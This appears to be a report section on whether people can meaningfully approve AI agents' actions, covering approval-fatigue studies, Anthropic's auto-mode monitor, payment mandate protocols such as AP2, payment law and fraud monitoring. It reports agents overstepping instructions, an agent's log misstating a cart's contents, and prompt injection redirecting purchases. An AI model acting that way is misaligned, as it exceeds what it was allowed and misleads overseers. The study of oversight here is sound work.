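A household that approved only purchases above a dollar would get one request a week, for a familiar basket of food. Programmers who supervise coding agents have a harder job, because an agent that must ask before each command can ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from these programmers, because researchers have studied them the most.

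Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who see request after request stop paying close attention to what they approve (*approval fatigue*). They are also subject to automation bias, and they gradually lose practice at the work itself. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, but several recent studies measured how well people oversee agents.

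### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve.

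The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people judge requests. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. A better test is to slip in a request that people should refuse and see whether they do.

Anthropic tested how well people judge approval requests with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved.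 Testers refused six that auto mode had allowed, and 110 got past both.

The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, describes a similar decline in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He says reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but may miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms, and concludes that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard". Hospitals have struggled with this for years, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2017 study of alert fatigue among users of medical software.

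Real users may be somewhat more careful than Anthropic's testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Some of the decline within sessions could also come from differences between people, since testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. But clearly dangerous commands should be easy to catch, and even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

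Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

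Many people avoid some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times.

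Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interrupting is also the only way to object while the agent works if someone has turned off approvals. People most often interrupted to supply or correct technical details, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions show that people are still watching at least some of the time, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

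### One harmful request in a thousand

When harmful requests are rare, even a reviewer who never gets tired can block far more good requests than harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but 70% is about five times the rate Anthropic measured. The reviewer would block seven harmful requests and about 200 good ones, so only about one block in 30 would be justified.

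Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If wrongly blocking a good transaction wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the average harmful transaction must lose at least $29 for the blocking to pay off, not counting the time spent reading 10,000 requests. The trade gets worse as agents improve, because if only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would still block about 200 good transactions to catch at most one harmful one.

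A manager who judged reviewers by accuracy or speed, as is common, would also favour someone who approved every request without reading it. That person would make the right decision 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the reviewer in this example.

When harmful requests are rare, reviewers have plenty of time to form bad habits before they see one. If about one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would see a harmful one about every three hours. A household that approved its grocery agent's four weekly transactions would see one about every five years.

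An experiment with programmers suggests that people may relax much sooner than that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the tests but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee the code was correct.

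Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available, or 39%. They caught 12 of the 24 that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by one correct solution. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants were also no better overall after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, people become more careful after a visible failure but lose that extra care after a single correct solution.

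The participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed, so asking "are you sure?" before an approval would probably do little good. The time they took was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the code.

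It is hard to say how these results would carry over to purchases. Spotting a subtle bug is harder than spotting the wrong brand of rice. But a third of the agent's solutions had silent defects, a far higher rate than a buyer would normally see, and the participants knew they were in a study.

### When the reviewer can't see the mistake

A careful person can still approve a bad purchase if the request leaves out what they need to know. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person gets the wrong evidence or sees it too late. The agent's authority needs a clear limit, and when it must stop and ask should depend on the risk. The reviewer needs the power to halt the action and an independent basis for judging it. That basis is hard to provide because most of what a reviewer knows about an agent's work comes from the agent.

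*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks much closer to shopping. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. The participants ran three tasks at once. One was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, which went wrong in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

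Another task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none worked out the right answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that assumption.

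In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people finished tasks and asked whether the answers were correct. They tried three kinds of summary:

| Summary of the agent's work | Wrong answers that people caught | Average time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 7 minutes |
| Written explanation with links to the evidence | 12 of 23 | 5 minutes |
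| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 9 minutes |

The questions differed from one format to the next, so the checklist may just have had easier ones. People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew their attention to those steps. Someone might similarly approve a hotel booking because the agent had searched three travel sites, without checking the dates.

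A third study combined the checklist with highlighted evidence and links to the websites. Twelve new participants judged half their tasks with this interface and half with the original one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original interface. With the new interface, people caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

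These reviews took nearly four minutes on average, more than 20 times the ten seconds assumed in the earlier estimates of how many reviewers the world would need. People still missed almost half the errors. Approving a $90 grocery order is easier than checking a research question, because the buyer already knows what they want. But a purchase that depends on the agent's research, such as the annual passes, would probably need this kind of checking, and an approval button that shows only the price would not help much.

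### Losing the skill to judge

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who knew more Python caught more defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If agents do people's work for them, people may lose the knowledge that helps them check it.

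The evidence for this loss of skill is suggestive but mostly comes from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study at several medical centres on whether endoscopists lose skill after they start using AI in colonoscopies, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The essay evidence doesn't show that anyone has become worse at approving payments. Few people will lose the ability to judge a routine purchase such as rice, but an engineer who stops choosing parts may eventually be unable to tell whether the agent chose the right $40,000 part.

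Skilled people also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers. Much of their oversight happens before the agent starts, when they set limits and work out a plan with it. They also watch it work and review the results. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers in this research treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on tests in this way lets silent defects through.

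Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approvals could make agents worse. Developers often train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove of their actions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could unintentionally reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. The feedback loop they describe is still a hypothesis, but it means a company shouldn't treat a high approval rate as proof that its agent is doing well.

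### Fewer and better requests

The most obvious remedy is to ask people less often, and we can use Anthropic's data on auto mode to estimate how much a filter could help.

Auto mode checks an action in two stages. Anthropic designed the first, a quick filter, to flag anything that might be dangerous. The model then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions before blocking any. In Anthropic's tests, the quick filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With both stages, the system missed 17% of the actions that overstepped but blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

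Suppose the same rates applied to the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, and that a person could take over the second stage:

| Who reviews | Requests a person reads | Harmful ones stopped, out of 10 | Good ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 10,000 | 7 | 200 |
| The quick filter, then a person | about 860 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Both stages of auto mode, with no person | 0 | 8.3 | 40 |

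With the filter, the person would do almost as well while reading less than a tenth as much. They might do better, because about one in 90 of the requests they saw would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000. But this works only if they read the requests that reach them. If they caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, the filter and the person together would stop just 1.3 of the ten harmful requests.

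Auto mode does best in this comparison, even against a reviewer far more careful than the testers. The margin is uncertain because its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 examples. A filter for dangerous commands might also do worse on purchases. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

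Auto mode's mistakes also suggest what to ask people about. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) had not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Users could easily correct such errors because they know what they meant. *Illusion of Control*, a paper on AI in finance, proposes sending people only the ambiguous cases. That would reduce fatigue, but it would miss cases where the software wrongly treats permission as clear.

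How an agent asks may matter too. When Claude Code stops by itself, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Choosing takes at least a little thought, whereas a yes-or-no request has an easy default. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that people can judge them together. The household could then review its grocery basket and the three data purchases as a single request.

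### Testing the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many other ways to improve review, and most of them need testing on people who supervise agents. Reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, take compulsory breaks, or switch between tasks. Some of these measures are unpopular, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A company could also assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A household can't easily do this, because the person who approves the shopping also wants it done.

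Planting errors is one of the more promising ideas. Airport security systems already insert images of fake threats into X-rays of luggage to test the people who screen it. A company could similarly add 100 fake harmful requests to the 10,000 purchase requests in the earlier example. This would add only 1% to the workload, and the reviewer would see a harmful request, real or fake, about once in every 92 requests instead of once in every 1,000.

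The planted requests would also show what share of harmful requests the reviewer catches. With only ten real ones, the company might never learn how many got through. If the reviewer caught 70 of the 100 fakes, their true detection rate for requests of that kind would probably be about 60% to 80%. A reviewer whose rate started to fall could take a break or move to other work. The fakes would have to resemble real problems, though, or the reviewer would only learn to spot fakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results for other purposes.

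Some indirect evidence suggests that feedback helps. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though they had just seen their results.

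Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such rules largely leave open whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. They add that overseers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work somewhere that rewards them for it. A person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day to meet a productivity target meets few of these conditions, even with the formal power to refuse.

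Amazon emphasizes responsibility more than approval. Under what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if they never approved the command. According to The Next Web, IBM also prefers accountability at every stage to a human in the loop, which it warns can amount to "liability laundering". Accountability gives people a reason to be careful when they set up an agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from making a bad payment, so Amazon also limits what each agent can do and prohibits some destructive actions outright.

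## Can a person set limits once instead of approving each payment?

The household could sign two mandates at the start of January. One would let its agent spend up to $120 a week at two shops until the end of March, and the other would cover price data. These two signatures would replace 52 approvals, 13 for grocery orders and 39 for one-cent data purchases. Most people who think approvals can't keep up with agents propose something like this. It works only if software can check the limits, and if the limits still match what the household wants in March.

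The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases an agent makes while its owner is away. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure logins. AP2 is still at an early stage. Its sample programs imitate payment companies instead of moving real money, and people are expected to delegate purchases fully only "in the near future", according to its documentation.

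### How a mandate works

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay, with which card and until when. For the weekly shop, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts both mandates and tells the household what it understands the request to be.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows the drafts to someone in the household, who approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. The signed mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without that key.
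3. Each week the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs a new pair of mandates for that exact basket and presents them together with the pair that the household signed.
5. The company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the limits and releases a payment code. The shop checks the basket, and the shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to it.
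6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The companies must run these checks in ordinary code, not with an AI model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message gives an agent new instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker. A tricked agent might try to spend $1,000, but the wallet would reject anything over $120.

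In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the household signed, what the agent bought and what each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify who should pay.

A mandate can be so narrow that signing it takes about as much effort as approving the purchase. An example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a payment of up to $200 to one shop and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent spends $199. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, which is sensible for security, but each expiry means another signature. If the grocery mandate lasted only a week, the household would sign as often as it now approves orders.

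The protocol lets a person set an amount range for each payment, approved payees and cards, a window of dates, a minimum interval between payments, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The grocery rule fits these limits as one payment a week of at most $120. A rule such as "$300 a month, in as many orders as we like" is harder to express, because a monthly mandate allows only one payment a month. The household would have to sign a new $300 budget each month that expires at the end of that month. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a company that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed, and can then ask the person to approve the basket directly.

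AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the limit on each payment in cents, but its example of that limit is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its definition of the budget specifies a currency but not whether the amount is in cents. If a wallet treated cents as dollars, an agent could spend a hundred times what its owner had signed for.

### The card companies' versions

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder, their instructions and the resulting purchase. The FIDO Alliance now has both projects. Its technology chief, Kaushik, explains that AP2 sets out how companies communicate a person's consent and Verifiable Intent sets out how they prove it.

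According to the project's description of itself, copied on Ecosyste.ms, software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but brand, colour and size are only context and are not enforced. An agent told to buy black shoes in size 42 for under $100 could apparently buy a brown pair in size 38 for $95 and pass the checks. Listing exact products would close this gap, as one of AP2's examples does for a gold trainer in a women's size 9, but the person would then have to do most of the shopping before handing the purchase to the agent.

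American Express published its own version, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. The customer approves instructions, such as which shop to use and the maximum budget, and the agent then gets a payment credential limited to those instructions. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes the main novelty as the card issuer seeing the instructions before the agent buys anything. The system had no live integrations at launch, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

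Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, identifies agents by cryptographic signatures attached to web requests, according to Headless Oracle's *Architecture v1.6.4*. These should help a shop tell a known agent from an unknown bot. American Express plans to issue payment credentials only to agents it has verified, whereas AP2 lets each shop decide which agents to trust. Common rules are still some way off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists identity standards for agents among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. The FIDO Alliance has one group working on how people delegate to agents securely, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and another on agents' payments, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa.

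An identity check shows which agent is requesting a payment, but not whether the agent is following its owner's instructions. Even a well-known agent can follow instructions that someone else planted in text it reads.

### Asking about the unusual purchases

Most designs combine mandates with some approvals. *AESP* checks each payment against eight rules, including a limit per payment, permitted hours, a list of approved recipients, a total budget and a review of the first payment to anyone new. If a payment fails any of them, the request goes to the owner's device. Raising a spending limit requires a biometric check, because an attacker could otherwise raise the limit and then spend more.

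The cost of a review suggests a rough threshold for approvals:

threshold = cost of a review ÷ (chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the reviewer catches)

Suppose a one-minute review costs 33 cents, one purchase in 100 is a total loss, and the reviewer catches half of those. Reviews then pay for themselves on purchases above $66. If only one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, the threshold rises to $660. The $90 grocery order falls between the two, so whether it is worth reviewing depends on how reliable the agent has been. If the household caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the threshold would be about $240 even with the less reliable agent.

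A cooling-off period gives people time to stop an action that the rules allowed. The household might have the shop wait three hours before charging the card, or wait a day before adding a new shop to the approved list. AP2 can set the earliest date for a payment, but its list of payment limits doesn't include a delay during which the owner can cancel. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to see the message, so three hours at night would achieve very little.

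European consumer law gives people 14 days to change their minds about most online purchases. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or tickets for an event on a fixed date. Google's leading example of an agent buying something while its owner is away is the purchase of limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. A delay could mean missing the tickets, but once the agent had bought them, the owner would have no legal right to return them.

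### Small limits add up

A limit on each payment says little about total spending. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which makes 200 payments a day and can spend up to $50 at a time without asking. Nobody would worry about a $50 payment, but the rule permits $1 million of spending a day:

100 agents × 200 payments × $50 = $1,000,000

| Extra limit | Most the agents could spend in a day |
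|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 |
| 20 payments per agent | $100,000 |
| $500 per agent | $50,000 |
| $5,000 for all the agents together | $5,000 |

If the company added another 100 agents, the first three totals would double and the last would stay the same.

AP2's budget covers a single mandate, and none of the payment limits AP2 lists applies across several. A company that signs a separate mandate for each agent can therefore cap each agent's spending, but not the total. Adding payees can also raise total spending if each payee has its own budget, as at the payments company Dakota. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also has an overall ceiling. The total would be even harder to track if agents passed mandates on to other agents, which AP2 doesn't yet cover.

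Enforcing a total limit requires a running count of spending. Suppose $1,000 of a shared budget is left and 100 agents each ask to spend $50 at the same moment. If the system checks every request against the balance before deducting any payment, it approves all 100 and the company spends $5,000. A system can avoid this by reserving the money as each request arrives, and *AESP* tracks such reservations.

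Reservations work only if one system tracks every payment, which no issuer does when agents use several cards and wallets. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services", a shared record that shops, card issuers and others could consult before, during and after a purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need with a household limit of $300 a month on groceries. At $90 an order, the first three orders would fit and the fourth would break the limit, even though the card was still valid and the shop had done nothing wrong. The proposal is a draft, and public comments closed at the end of September 2026.

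A cruder remedy, which needs no shared record, is for the company to put $5,000 on a prepaid card or in a crypto wallet and give the agents access to no other money. The agents then can't spend more than $5,000 in total, however many mandates they hold, unless someone sets the account to refill automatically.

Total budgets also solve most of the problem with tiny payments, like many of those Hodge counted on x402. These payments fall below any sensible limit per payment, and a limit on the number of payments could stop an agent halfway through a legitimate task. A budget of $2 a year would cover the grocery agent's $1.56 in data costs and would stop a runaway agent after 200 one-cent payments.

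### When the mandate is wrong

ABC Money cites an NMI survey in which 60% of respondents worried that an agent would overspend and 58% that it would buy the wrong thing. Mandates are much better at preventing overspending than at preventing wrong purchases.

Software can enforce only the terms it can check. In an example from AP2's documentation, someone wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Ordinary code can check the price, but it can't check "close" until someone decides which rows count. AP2 has the agent repeat the request back before the person signs, and it lets a shop that is unsure bring the buyer back to confirm. Nobody seems to have tested how often people notice a mistake in what the agent repeats back. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people overlooked many of an agent's wrong assumptions, so some mistakes would probably get through.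 But someone who signs a few mandates a year can give each one more attention than someone who answers four requests a week.

A mandate can also become wrong after the person has signed it. If a child in the household developed a nut allergy in February, the agent could go on buying peanut butter until the end of March without breaking any limit. An earlier expiry date would stop these purchases sooner. A draft by two authors on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes that software also check outside conditions at the moment of payment, such as whether the account still has money in it. But the software could check only the conditions that someone had thought to write down, and those wouldn't include an allergy the child didn't yet have.

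The household could cancel the mandate if it had a quick way to do so. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticises an earlier version of AP2 because a compromised agent would keep running until someone noticed and every payment processor updated its list of approved agents. BIAN is promoting a rival design, but AP2 version 0.2 doesn't fully answer the objection. It recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, which is little help if that agent has gone wrong, so blocking the card would probably be safer.

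AP2 relies on its limits to contain the damage from a manipulated agent. They cap the loss, but the cap can be high. An agent that filled every basket with overpriced food from an approved shop could waste $1,560 in 13 weeks without exceeding the household's limits. The shop wouldn't normally know about the $120 limit, because AP2 shows each company only the terms it needs to check. But one company may act as both shop and wallet, and it could then see the limit and price the basket at $119. The agent also drafts the mandate, so a manipulated agent could propose a $500 limit, which a hurried person might sign.

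*AESP* aims for its rules to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions, while blocking or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones. It presents these figures as hypotheses and includes a plan for testing them. The company with 100 agents makes 20,000 payments a day, so even a 5% rate could leave up to 1,000 legitimate payments needing a person's attention. At ten seconds each, that would take almost three hours a day. The limits also offer no protection if the agent finds a way to reach the signing software without going through the rules.

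### What payment law requires

In the European Union, banks and card issuers must apply *strong customer authentication* to most online payments. Customers prove who they are with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). A rule called dynamic linking also ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee, so a change to either makes it invalid.

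An advance mandate fits this badly. "Up to $120 at either of two shops" names neither an exact amount nor a single payee. The agent names both when it signs for the basket, but by then the household isn't there to authenticate anything. Advance mandates will therefore often need one of the exemptions:

| Exemption | Main condition | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | Up to €30 each, until €100 in total or five payments since the last authentication | Price data |
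| Trusted payees | The customer has put the seller on a list that their bank keeps | The two grocery shops |
| Recurring payments | Same amount to the same payee | Subscriptions, but not groceries |
| Low-risk payments | Up to €500, if the payment company's fraud rate is low enough | One-off purchases |
| Corporate payments | A dedicated business process that regulators consider secure enough | A company's purchasing agents |

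Banks may use these exemptions but don't have to, so an agent can't count on them. For small payments, the bank can also choose whether to track the number of payments or the total amount spent. If a European household's agent bought three pieces of data a week at a cent each, it would reach a limit of five payments in under two weeks, but would take about 64 years to reach a limit of €100.

A customer can also authenticate an agreement once and let the seller initiate later charges, as with a phone bill that varies from month to month. If the agreement didn't state an exact amount and a charge is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund. A grocery shop could use the same arrangement, though it's debatable whether a payment counts as seller-initiated when the buyer's own agent requested it.

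These rules come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards. EU negotiators reached a deal on a replacement in November 2025, but it includes a long transition, and the existing rules still apply in late 2026.

American law has no general equivalent of dynamic linking and focuses on who bears the loss. Regulation E, which covers consumers' bank accounts and debit cards, limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it is missing. The loss can reach $500 if they take longer, and more if they ignore a bank statement for over 60 days. A separate rule sets the limit at $50 for credit cards.

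A payment normally counts as authorised if the customer gave someone their card and permission to use it. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the customer is fully liable even when that person exceeds the permission, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop that person's payments. The commentary is about people, and it's unclear whether it also covers software. If it does, a consumer who gives an agent a debit card could be liable even for payments that break the limits they set. If a criminal hijacked the agent, the customer would have a better case, because the regulation protects customers whose card details a thief obtained by fraud. Visa warns that lawmakers didn't write the existing rules with this kind of delegation in mind, and that there may be no clear precedents yet.

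Regulation E already allows something like a mandate. For regular payments that vary in amount, a customer can agree to receive a notice only when a payment falls outside a chosen range.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover a grocery agent. High-risk systems include safety components in certain products, and AI used for listed purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Even for these, the Act generally requires oversight that suits the risk, not a person's approval of each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing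 them by up to 16 months for the listed uses.

### Who pays for a mistake within the limits

Suppose the agent spends $110 on the wrong groceries at an approved shop. The household authorised the payment and the shop delivered what the agent ordered, so rules on unauthorised payments in Europe and the United States would not normally entitle the household to a refund. The household bears the loss unless the shop accepts a return or the household has a claim against the company that provides the agent, which depends on the contract and on consumer law.

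Luke Gebb, the head of global innovation at American Express, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) in April that how to handle a mistake made by the agent alone "has not been figured out". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* nevertheless states that the company will "in the future" protect eligible customers from losses when a registered agent's purchase departs from the instructions they approved. This protection was not yet available in October 2026. The terms cover credit cards that the company issues in the United States, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. Claims may fail if the instructions used subjective words such as "best" or "really nice".

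The customer's protection would depend heavily on how they worded the mandate. If the household approved "groceries up to $120", almost any food would match, and the household would probably have no claim. If it approved a list that included brown rice and the agent bought white, the purchase would not match the mandate. Few households would write and update a detailed list for $90 of food, but a company buying a $40,000 part should put the whole specification in the mandate.

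## Can monitoring and sampling replace approval in advance?

A household that finds a mistake on its agent's receipt can return the goods and set stricter limits on what the agent may do. Monitoring and sampling allow similar corrections across very large numbers of transactions. Software monitors every transaction, people examine a small share, and someone stops or reverses the ones that go wrong. Banks and stock exchanges have worked roughly like this for years. The results have been good for card payments, but there have been some major failures in trading.

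### Card payments

People made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or 3,500 a second. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and its central bank (ECB), counts 17.06 million of these as fraudulent, about one in 6,500. The fraud came to €1.3 billion, or 33 cents for every €1,000 spent. Agents buy online, where fraud is more common and affects about one card payment in 1,500.

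It would take about 140,000 people to review each of those payments for ten seconds, so software scores them instead. Visa's *Security at network scale* describes a system that checks each payment against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. In 2018, Visa already processed more than 127 billion transactions.

Stripe, which processes online payments, gives the error rate of a similar system in *How we built it*. The system examines more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, then lets it through, blocks it or sends it for extra checks. It wrongly blocks 0.1% of good payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, it would therefore block about 1,000 good ones and catch at most about 1,000 fraudulent ones, so at least about half its blocks would be mistakes. Shops can tolerate this because a customer whose payment is blocked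 can usually try another card.

Stripe's staff study past attacks in detail, look for shared traits such as throwaway email addresses, and meet every week to discuss new kinds of fraud. What they learn goes into the next version of the model.

People can often undo a card payment, which also makes mistakes easier to tolerate. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* explains that American credit card customers have 60 days from the statement date to dispute a charge. For debit cards and bank transfers, banks must generally investigate a reported error within ten business days. A reversal moves the loss to a bank or a shop, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both will face more of these claims when agents book the wrong hotel. In Europe, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024, but about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, which move money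 directly between bank accounts.

Software can score an agent's payment as fast as it scores a person's, but knowing what to look for is much harder. In over 90% of card fraud by value, the thief issued the payment order, so the cardholder can recognise a payment they never made. But an agent that buys the wrong thing uses valid credentials at a normal shop for a normal amount.

A closer precedent is scams in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. These scams accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. An agent that follows instructions planted on a web page is much like that customer, and in both cases the bank sees an ordinary payment from the right account. It is discouraging that customers bear 85% of the losses on these transfers.

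Agents' owners may also find mistakes harder to reverse than fraud. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that American credit card law lets customers dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Owners might be able to back out of some agents' purchases this way, but a shop that delivered exactly what the agent ordered would have good grounds to contest the dispute. Fraud models are also trained partly on customers' complaints, and a household that never reads its receipts won't supply any.

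### Algorithmic trading

Trading firms let software place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. Two failures shaped the rules they now follow.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. This "Flash Crash" briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). American regulators traced the start to a program selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Other algorithms began trading the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

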